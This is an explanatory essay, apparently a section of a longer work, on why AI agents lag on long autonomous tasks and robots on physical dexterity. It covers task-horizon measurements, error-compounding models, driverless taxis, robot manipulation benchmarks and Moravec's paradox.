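AI companies have begun to publish how their own agents perform on real jobs. The writer Ramez Naam collected these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

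METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 to 27 times as long as these. Naam reports a larger gap, 33 to 41 times, because he compares the companies' figures with extrapolations to newer models. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks whose results a machine can check.

Part of the gap exists because METR and the companies count human time differently. A specialist may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take. If the companies used their own specialists' times, they would count a four-hour METR task as a 24-minute task. That would account for most of the difference from Claude Mythos Preview but leave a three- to fourfold gap in Naam's comparison. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend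 would predict. A difference in counting explains this less easily, because it would shift the whole series without changing its rate of growth.

METR also spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their use of models as assistants. But METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

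### Errors and repairs

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. Small error rates can produce this pattern. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs no mistakes completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. At the same repair rate, it completes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time.

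If an agent makes mistakes on a share e of steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes, it has a 50% chance of getting through about 0.69 / (e × (1 − r)) steps. With e at 1%, that is 69 steps without repair, 690 if the agent repairs 90% of its mistakes, and about 1,400 if it repairs 95%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the agent's horizon, even if it gets no better at single steps. This may be one reason horizons kept doubling while chatbots' individual replies seemed to change only a little.

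On OSWorld, Qwen-CUA-Max took 207 steps per task on average. If it never repaired a mistake, it would need to get about 99.3% of its steps right to complete 21.2% of such tasks. This figure is rough, because the tasks vary in length and agents do repair some errors, but an agent could complete only one task in five while rarely going wrong on any given step.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. A program crash makes the error obvious. But if an agent misreads a date and builds a schedule on it, each later step may follow correctly from the wrong date, so the agent sees nothing wrong. The later it finds the mistake, the more work it has to redo.

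### Testing a constant failure rate

The simplest model of long tasks assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. Under this model, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

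The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. An AI with an 80% chance of completing each task will complete three in a row about 51% of the time, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32). Its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, fairly close to the predicted 0.32. Toby Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

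Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older suite. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 was less reliable than a constant failure rate predicts on tasks of half an hour to an hour and a half, and more likely to succeed on tasks longer than five hours.

Noise could explain some of this. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, and 27 minutes is about a quarter of the lower bound. But other models deviate in the same direction. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate after a new analysis fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. In that curve the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if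 k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37.

A k of 0.6 would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, still well above the 27 minutes METR found. Ord was puzzled that the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was about the same as for other agents, since a lower k would have explained the discrepancy.

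The choice of curve matters most for estimates at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does. So METR's data aren't enough to determine the length of task at which an agent would fail only once in a hundred tries.

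A falling curve also does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks in a suite and sixteen hours on the other half. Its failure rate on each task is constant, but over the whole suite its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Nearly all the longer tasks it completes are of the easier kind, so its failure rate seems to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

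Ruiqi Zhao proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If METR's curve fits and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, the failure rate within each task could fall, stay constant or rise. Success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish these cases, however many tasks are tested.

Zhao's remedy is to look at repeated runs of the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks of some length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both will succeed 50% of the time. GPT-5 would fall in between, at about 42%, if it had a 50% chance on each task in its uncertain third. Differences between tasks therefore seem to account for much of the shape of METR's curves.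 Zhao cites supporting work by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

When Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs, no model showed clear evidence that its failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results suggested that the rate rises, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. That finding depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify, including that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed on people. The apparent rise could also mean that as tasks take people longer, their difficulty for agents grows even faster. To choose between these explanations,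 researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

### What a conversation does not require

A short conversation has few steps. If each of a machine's four or so messages in a five-minute San Diego game had a 5% chance of containing a blunder that gave it away, the machine would get through all four without a blunder 81% of the time. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal error at each step would complete a hundred-step job less than 1% of the time. Qwen-CUA-Max needed about 207 steps and 135,000 tokens of output for each OSWorld task, so even a tiny error rate matters.

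In a conversation, the other person also repairs errors. Users rephrase questions that a chatbot misunderstands and ask what it meant when a reply makes no sense. Most mistakes do little harm because nothing depends on them a minute later. An agent working alone has to find and fix its own errors.

METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that holds a million five-minute conversations has done a five-minute task a million times, and its errors in one conversation do not carry over to the next. A month of project work cannot be divided this way, because what the agent does in the fourth week depends on what it got wrong in the first.

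## Robots in trials and in use

In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. At least one physical skill was therefore in commercial use more than four years before a machine passed a controlled three-party Turing test, as GPT-4.5 did in San Diego by winning most of its tests. Drones and four-legged robots have also improved greatly over the past decade, but robots' ability to handle objects has lagged far behind. In 2026 the better robot programs succeed at most short household tasks in a laboratory, but they do worse, sometimes much worse, when the objects or the task are new to them.

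### Walking and flying

In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, the Berkeley roboticist names drones and four-legged robots as the two great successes of the past decade. Once engineers got drones to hover stably, they could control the drones' movements precisely. Four-legged robots needed better motors and model predictive control, in which the robot's computer predicts how its body would move under different commands, carries out the best one for a moment, and then recalculates. Combined with machine learning, this method lets the robots walk over rubble and jump over obstacles. Some can roll down a few stairs, get up and keep going. The Chinese company Unitree sells a four-legged robot for about $2,000.

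Humanoid robots that dance and do backflips are harder to judge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, reports a conference discussion in which Deepak Pathak, who runs the robot-software company Skild AI, and one of its investors agreed that programming a backflip is much easier than getting a robot to climb stairs. In a backflip the robot mostly has to control its own body, but on stairs it has to keep correcting its movements according to what it sees.

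Pathak and his investor have software to sell, but Brooks, who is scornful of most humanoid companies, agrees with them about the acrobatics. He writes that humanoids perform their routines on hard surfaces, after training for that exact floor and those walls. They can't wander through a place they have never seen, where a towel or a sheet of cardboard on the floor might make them slip. Four-legged robots handle unfamiliar places much better, but they are wider than a person, their feet still slip, and they can't open unfamiliar doors.

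In January 2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a home robot that could get around a cluttered house and handle even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which can climb steps, because their fast-moving legs are unsafe around children and they can do nothing in a house except move around.

Safety is a particular problem for robots that balance on two legs. Industrial robots have a button that cuts the power to their motors, but a humanoid without power may fall on whoever is standing next to it. Many manufacturers are now introducing lighter humanoids, which do less damage when they fall but can't carry much or support an elderly person.

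### Driverless taxis

When Waymo (2020) announced its Phoenix service, it said that a blind man, Steve Mahan, had taken the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads five years earlier. The car had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), a few hundred selected customers had been riding without a safety driver since the summer of 2019, under agreements not to discuss it publicly. Carscoops reported that the area opened to everyone in 2020 covered about 50 square miles.

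UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Waymo's service grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, in 15 markets. State data provide an independent check for California, where Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, though the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

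Driving takes less physical skill than housework. Brooks counts only three controls (steering, engine power and braking), and the car should touch nothing but the road. But driving leaves very little room for error. In his interview, Goldberg compares it with sorting parcels, where a company can tolerate dropping about 1% of the packages, while a small error on the road can kill someone. Developers of driverless cars therefore needed only simple movements, but those movements had to be extremely reliable. One way to make the cars more reliable was to choose where they would drive.

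Another was to keep people available to help. The companies don't publicise how often their cars call for help, but Brooks writes that people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control: The Role of Remote Assistance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles of driving an hour for each assistant. If a car called for help every three miles, each assistant would get a new request about every 32 seconds. So either most requests take only seconds to handle or cars call for help much less often than that.

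The number of assistants matters most when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software treats these as four-way stops but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm, and the requests piled up until stationary taxis blocked intersections. Waymo also uses an app called Honk to pay people around $20 a time for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

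In 2026, Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators of driverless vehicles, and all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote helpers. But the senator's findings cite a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this claim.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), three taxis had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier trouble with school buses, flooded streets and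 closed freeway ramps, and says the November incidents came after the company had tried to fix its problem with construction zones.

These failures involve situations that a driver meets only occasionally, and Waymo's average record is better. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. Driverless taxis are an exception to the claim that conversation came first, because the public has used them since 2020. They are a weaker exception if the standard is driving wherever and whenever a competent person can, since they still work only in areas the company has chosen.

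### How a model turns pictures and words into movements

Most recent work on handling objects uses vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting control policy predicts the robot's next movements much as a language model predicts the next word.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes this mathematically. The observation, o, combines the camera images, an instruction such as "put the sponge in the pot", and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and gripper position. The model outputs a short sequence of actions, A, drawn from the probability distribution p(A | o). The actions might specify how far the gripper moves in each direction, how it turns, and whether it closes. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes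 new pictures, and runs the model again.

Models commonly produce the numbers in one of two ways. Some, such as OpenVLA, divide each direction of movement into small intervals and treat each interval as a word, so a movement becomes a short sentence. Others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and refine them in several passes into a smooth motion.

A longer sequence gives smoother movement, but if the sponge slips just after the robot takes its pictures, the robot can't correct for this until it looks again. A model that sees only the current moment has no record of what it has done, so if a pot of soup looks the same before and after someone salts it, the model will do the same thing both times. Images and text from the internet can teach a model what a sponge looks like and that sponges go with dirty pots, but not how hard to squeeze one.

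### What the trials found

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared several models on the same four physical tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding a pair of shorts. The best model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time under familiar conditions. Its success rate dropped about 5 points when the researchers moved the objects and about 14 points with objects it had not seen. ACT, a smaller model that learns a task from demonstrations without pretraining like π0's, fell from 48% to 5% with unseen objects. OpenVLA and RDT-1B, another large pretrained model, succeeded only about 13% of the time even in the familiar setup.

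Starting with a large pretrained model can help a great deal with new objects, but it doesn't guarantee success. Even π0's result is well short of what a household would want. A robot that succeeds at each of four chores 72% of the time would finish all four only about 27% of the time. With unseen objects, where its success rate is lower, it would finish all four about 11% of the time.

Robot trials are slow and laborious, so researchers run few of them. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce cheaply, gave each model five attempts per task. One model folded a towel all five times but stacked a block only twice. Under changed conditions, it folded the towel four times and never stacked the block. A model that succeeds in three of five attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so five attempts give only a rough estimate of how well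 a model performs a single task.

Averages can also mislead. In one set of results from that benchmark, a model's average on the three tasks included in both sets fell from 67% under familiar conditions to 60% under changed ones. Its overall average rose from 48% to 60% because the changed set left out the two tasks it did worst, opening an oven and wiping a whiteboard.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports better figures for its model, VLAct, from the developers' own tests with ten attempts per task. VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of short tasks with one arm, against 77.5% for a version without the extra pretraining, and in 72% of tasks that needed two arms, against 44%. It scored 86.6% on clearing a table, but this is the share of steps completed, not the share of attempts that left the table clean. On long tasks under new conditions, scored the same way, it reached 82.5%, against 47.5% for the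 version without the extra pretraining.

New tasks seem harder than new objects. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a later version of π0, on tasks that researchers run in simulation. Its success rate on tasks it had trained on ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for fitting a ring onto a square peg. On unfamiliar tasks it averaged 24%. It could turn off a light and close a microwave, but it failed at tasks such as closing a laptop and putting an umbrella in a stand.

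The real-robot benchmarks varied the objects and their positions, but a stranger's home also changes the furniture, lighting and floor. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that homes, unlike factories, also require long tasks and a wide variety of unseen objects. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities in simulated kitchens, bedrooms and gardens, gives some idea of the difficulty. A robot passes a task only if it meets every condition. A 2025 competition consisted of fifty of these tasks, and so few attempts passed that *How VLAs (Really) Work* used a partial-credit score to analyse even the winning model.

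None of these success rates accounts for time. Brooks complains that the humanoids in company videos usually pick things up with a simple pinch, and too slowly to be useful in practice. A robot that folds shorts correctly but takes ten times as long as a person might still be useful overnight at home, but hardly in a commercial laundry.

### Robots with jobs

Robots already handle objects commercially in places where the job varies little. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort and stack parcels in postal depots and warehouses. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he writes that in four years they have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. If those data cover all the packages, each machine sorts about 520 an hour. Each drops a package a few times an hour, well under 1% at that rate, and people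 help when this happens.

These figures come from a founder, but they describe routine commercial work, and they show that the success rate a robot needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. A 99% success rate is good enough for sorting parcels but not for carrying a frail person to the bathroom.

Humanoids have accomplished much less. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz's New York Times profile of Brooks, mentions videos of humanoids folding laundry, putting away toys and sorting components in a BMW factory in South Carolina. The start-up 1X Technologies was offering a home robot for $20,000, with delivery in 2026. The robot can do little on its own, so the company's employees were to control it remotely for some tasks and teach it new ones in the process. Brooks writes that every current plan for humanoids in customers' homes depends on a remote operator, and that in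 live demonstrations someone is always steering the robot when it handles things.

Some people in the industry are nearly as cautious. In a Wall Street Journal story that Brooks quotes, Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the start-up Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics told Fernholz that he disagrees with Brooks on one important point. He thinks a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. The parcel machines are some evidence for his view, since they are useful with grippers far less capable than a hand, although they do only one kind of work.

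### The data gap

Goldberg thinks the main reason chatbots are ahead of robots is the amount of training data. Language models learned from text and images that already existed. A robot needs recordings that combine video with the motor commands that produced the movement, and few of these existed. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote contained about one year of data.

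Goldberg doesn't explain the conversion from data to years, but it is easy to reconstruct for text. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 17.5 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train the LLaMA model in the San Diego tests, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

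Goldberg calculates that a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive if it needed 100,000 years of data and collection continued at the current rate of one year of data per year. He does not mean this as a forecast. If annual collection doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would need ten years. The comparison with reading is also loose, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels contain different amounts of information, and nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot requires. The estimate does show that existing data aren't enough for robots to repeat what language models did.

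Researchers usually collect robot data by recording a robot's cameras and joints while someone teleoperates it through the same task many times. This is slow, so they have looked for other sources.

Simulation works well for flying and walking, which is part of the reason those skills improved so quickly, but it works badly for handling objects. The result of a grasp depends on tiny deformations, on where the edges of two surfaces meet, and on friction that changes with microscopic roughness. A simulation can get these details wrong even when it looks perfect. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

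Another possible source of training data is video of people. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's figure, and much of it shows hands at work. Even if all of it were usable, it would supply only about a third of his 100,000 years. Video also doesn't record motor commands, and software can track a hand only roughly in a two-dimensional image. Goldberg does not expect anyone to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

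The remaining option is for robots to collect data while they work. Pathak argues that the first company to deploy robots will win because they will gather the data that improve the next version. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 23 years of driving data, slightly more than Ambi's machines collected in four years. But Waymo's data are about driving. Nobody can collect data from general-purpose robots because they don't exist yet, and most factory robots repeat one movement all day.

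Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using older engineering methods, which calculate movements from geometry and physics, to make robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots can then collect varied data and take on neighbouring tasks, as Ambi's did when they went from sorting packages to stacking them. He accepts that learning from data will eventually prevail, and disagrees with the enthusiasts only about when. His own company works this way. Other roboticists remain divided over whether to concentrate on more data or on engineering, according to The Robot Report's account of a published debate among researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich.

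### Hands and touch

More of the same data might not be enough. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind, because people use touch constantly when they handle things and nobody has a good way to record it. Unlike language and pictures, touch has no standard form that computers can store and transmit. In his view, training robots mostly on video leaves out the forces that determine whether a robot holds an egg or breaks it. According to Fernholz, other researchers reply that they can add touch sensors to robots or use readings from a robot's own motors while a person steers it. It isn't clear whether these methods will be cheap enough.

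Goldberg describes a problem that better sensors would not solve. If someone pushes a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns away from the finger. The direction depends on contacts underneath the pencil that nobody can see, so no model can predict exactly where it will go. People have the same difficulty, and they get around it by what he calls caging, which means putting their fingers around the object so that it can't escape and then closing them. Caging needs fingers, and an articulated hand can have around 20 separate movements to control, on top of the six a robot needs to place its hand anywhere at any angle. Cloth, cables and bags are harder still, because they change shape as the hand moves them.

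Suction cups avoid much of this. The cup bends to fit the object and suction holds it, so the robot only has to choose a good spot. Brooks says these grippers have improved a lot in the past eight years and now pick items out of jumbled piles much better than any robot hand. He suspects that useful dexterity will come from specialized tools like these, made for handling fruit, clothing or small parts. A robot with such tools could be very successful without matching a human hand.

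### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions with dates, and he has scored them every year since. In most of them he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. These are some of them, with his comments from the latest two scorecards.

| Prediction | Not before | Brooks's latest comment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational agent with long-term memory that doesn't fall into obvious patterns | 2023 in the laboratory | Too optimistic, because models lack lasting memory |
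| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in the laboratory, 2028 in use | Nobody has shown one |
| Robot that gets around almost any American home | 2026 in the laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | Nobody has shown one |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | Laboratory robots for single tasks only |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress, except in suction grippers |
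| Driverless taxi in a major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but has people in the loop |

Brooks says his predictions held up pretty well, though they were a little too optimistic. The record deserves some caution, because a forecast that something will not happen before 2030 is wrong only if it happens sooner. His taxi forecast faced the hardest test, since the service appeared about eight years before his date. A passenger in San Francisco could reasonably call that a clear miss, but Brooks does not, because the service uses remote assistants and Waymo's cars often stop somewhere other than where the passenger wants.

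In 2025 he added predictions for the ten years to 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids to stay too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. A single demonstration that leads to a product could prove these predictions wrong, so they are a better test of his judgement.

In his 2018 list, Brooks allowed for a good conversational agent in the laboratory in 2023 and in use by 2025, before any of the home robots. Language models were still obscure when he wrote it. He reasoned that a working agent could spread quickly because smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo were already in people's homes.

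## Moravec's paradox as an explanation of the order

Brooks expected machines to hold a conversation before they could be useful around the house, and the usual explanation for that order is Moravec's paradox. The phrase refers to an observation about 1980s computers, a theory of why it held, and a rule people now use to guess which jobs machines will take next. A person can accept one of these and reject the others.

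### The statement of 1988 and the argument behind it

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that programmers could fairly easily get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about was hard and perhaps impossible. The popular version is much broader. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

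Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended not to survive, so natural selection kept improving the parts of the brain used for these abilities. In people these parts are large and efficiently organised, and they work mostly outside awareness, so picking up a cup feels effortless. People rarely admire the ability to see and move either, because almost all humans and most animals have it.

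Abstract thought, by contrast, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had little time to improve it, so people do it slowly and make many mistakes. Moravec concluded that reasoning feels hard because people are poorly equipped for it, and that it "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it."

Arithmetic was Moravec's clearest example. By 1873 William Shanks had spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about chess. Magnus Carlsen is far better than most people, but people in general are bad at chess, and a computer can play much better without much computation.

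The last step of the argument is that the longer evolution has spent perfecting a skill, the more engineers should have to reproduce. This is the weakest step, because engineers don't have to copy evolution's solution. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that early researchers often made this point by saying that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating a bird. Engineers can also use a training procedure to find a solution that they could not have written themselves.

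Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. So his claim that reasoning is easy applies only to problems like checkers, where the rules specify everything that matters, and not to open-ended conversation.

### A description, a theory and a forecasting rule

Moravec's 1988 statement accurately described the computers of its time. It compared perception and movement with a few closed problems, which have fixed rules and complete information. In 1991 he still said that computers matched people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought", and he counted common sense among the things they did badly. The 1988 statement doesn't mention open-ended conversation or long projects, so it can't by itself explain when computers became capable of either.

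The theory adds that skills are hard to engineer because they are old. This causal claim could be false even if the description is true, because old skills may also be the ones that researchers had no training examples for, or that nobody could put into rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the second difficulty in 1966 by saying that we can know more than we can tell. A programmer who can't explain how she recognises a face can't write instructions for doing it, however long ago the skill evolved.

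The forecasting rule predicts that the harder people find a task, the sooner machines will take it over, so machines should take over scientific research before they can fold clothes. To be useful, the rule has to hold for tasks that nobody has yet tried to automate, and Moravec's examples from 1988 can't establish that it does.

### Conversation, long projects and physical skill

Language is a recent skill by evolutionary standards. Nobody knows when it began, but most estimates fall within the past few hundred thousand years, and writing is only about five thousand years old. Moravec's theory therefore predicts that machines would produce fluent text early, and they did.

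Dealing with other people, however, is an old skill. Apes and monkeys form alliances, deceive one another and keep track of who is friendly with whom, so the ancestors we share with them probably did too. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists socialising, recognising emotions and grasping an object among the skills that are hard for computers under the paradox. Moravec put social interaction on a peak of his 1998 landscape. On that view, a machine that passes for human with strangers should have arrived late.

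A five-minute typed chat involves both language and social interaction, so the theory can predict an early or a late arrival, depending on how someone describes the task. One possible defense is that typing removes the old parts of social life, such as faces, gestures and tone of voice, and leaves the recent part. This is plausible, but people who make this distinction now already know that text came first. Researchers could still test it. If it is right, the same system should do much worse at passing for human face to face, even with a convincing body, than by text.

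Long office projects fit the theory badly. Drawing up accounts, planning a building and writing a legal brief are all recent skills, yet machines learned to chat before they could do such work reliably. A defender might answer that a long project also depends on old abilities, such as pursuing a goal for days and noticing when something has gone wrong. That may be right, but again the theory fits only after someone redescribes the task.

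The accumulation of errors explains the delay in autonomous work more directly than Moravec's theory, which ranks skills by how recently they evolved and doesn't account for how long a job lasts. Programming for ten minutes and programming for a month use equally recent skills, but the month has far more steps that can go wrong.

Physical skill gives the theory its best support, since robots still handle unfamiliar objects poorly. But the theory doesn't explain the order within physical skill as well. If a skill's age alone determined how hard it is to engineer, walking should be harder than handling objects, because animals have walked on land for more than 350 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are less than 100 million years old. Yet four-legged robots now walk over rubble, while robots' ability to use their hands has improved much more slowly.

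### Erdil's revision: selection as well as age

Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age only partly explains how hard it is to automate. He notes that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people can. He proposes that skills are hard to automate when they are both old and strongly selected for, meaning that being better at them made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

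Seeing and moving are old abilities that have been under strong selection. Communication is also old, but Erdil thinks it faced little selection until human culture began to develop quickly, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species do it badly. General reasoning may matter a great deal to people, but it is too new for selection to have done much. Natural selection is slow even when a trait is very useful. In a laboratory, bacteria that resist an antibiotic can take hundreds of generations to outnumber the others, even when resistance benefits them enormously.

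Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain have a billion years of experience encoded in them, which can suggest that the genome specifies the strengths of the brain's connections. Erdil also points out that the genome is too small to do this. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and, at two bits for each, can hold at most about 750 megabytes (Erdil puts it at around 400), which is less than 1/100,000 of the space needed.

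Evolution therefore can't have set each connection in the brain, as developers do when they train a neural network. At most it produced the network's design, its learning method, and some basic instincts, and each person then learns from their own experience. For an old skill, evolution has had a long time to improve the learning method and the body, including the eyes.

Erdil then estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. Leading AI systems already use at least this much computation and far more data. He infers that the brain has better learning methods for at least some tasks, because AI systems that used their data as well as a brain does would be superhuman. The brain's methods aren't better for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in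 ten seconds and answer questions about them.

This leads to the prediction that machines will master a skill early if evolution has not optimised it much and developers can train them on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil argues that language is new in evolutionary terms, so it isn't surprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

However, people are also far more efficient than machines at learning language. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 146 million words. Meta trained LLaMA-3.1, the version in the San Diego tests, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 70,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of that text taught the model facts that no single person knows, but the brain's advantage still doesn't seem to be confined to skills that evolved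 long ago. Developers had enough text to make up for an inefficient method of learning language.

### Variation between people as a signal

Selection also tends to reduce differences between people. If a trait matters greatly for survival, nearly everyone ends up close to the best achievable design. Erdil gives the example of metabolism, where nobody has genes that make their body ten times as energy-efficient as other people's. But he thinks genetic differences could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so mathematics looks hard and walking looks easy.

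He therefore suggests using the gap between the best performers and the typical person as one rough signal, among many, of how soon machines will master a task. The comparison only makes sense between people with equal training, because otherwise the gap partly reflects differences in practice.

On this basis Erdil expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. The deciding factor was dexterity rather than working in person, since teachers and pharmacists have to be present but need little dexterity. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast the opposite order for two such tasks, expecting machines to be able to wire a house before they could write a research paper.

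AI has since improved quickly at programming, as Erdil expected, but most accounts of AI would have predicted that. Management is a more revealing case because people differ enormously in how well they run a large organisation, which by his signal of human variation should mean it is automated early. Erdil instead expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, because he thought the shortage of data would be particularly severe in management.

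Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) turned Erdil's ideas into scores for about 19,000 job tasks in the United States. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the knowledge is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has a better method. Management, science and engineering were the occupations most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction were the least exposed.

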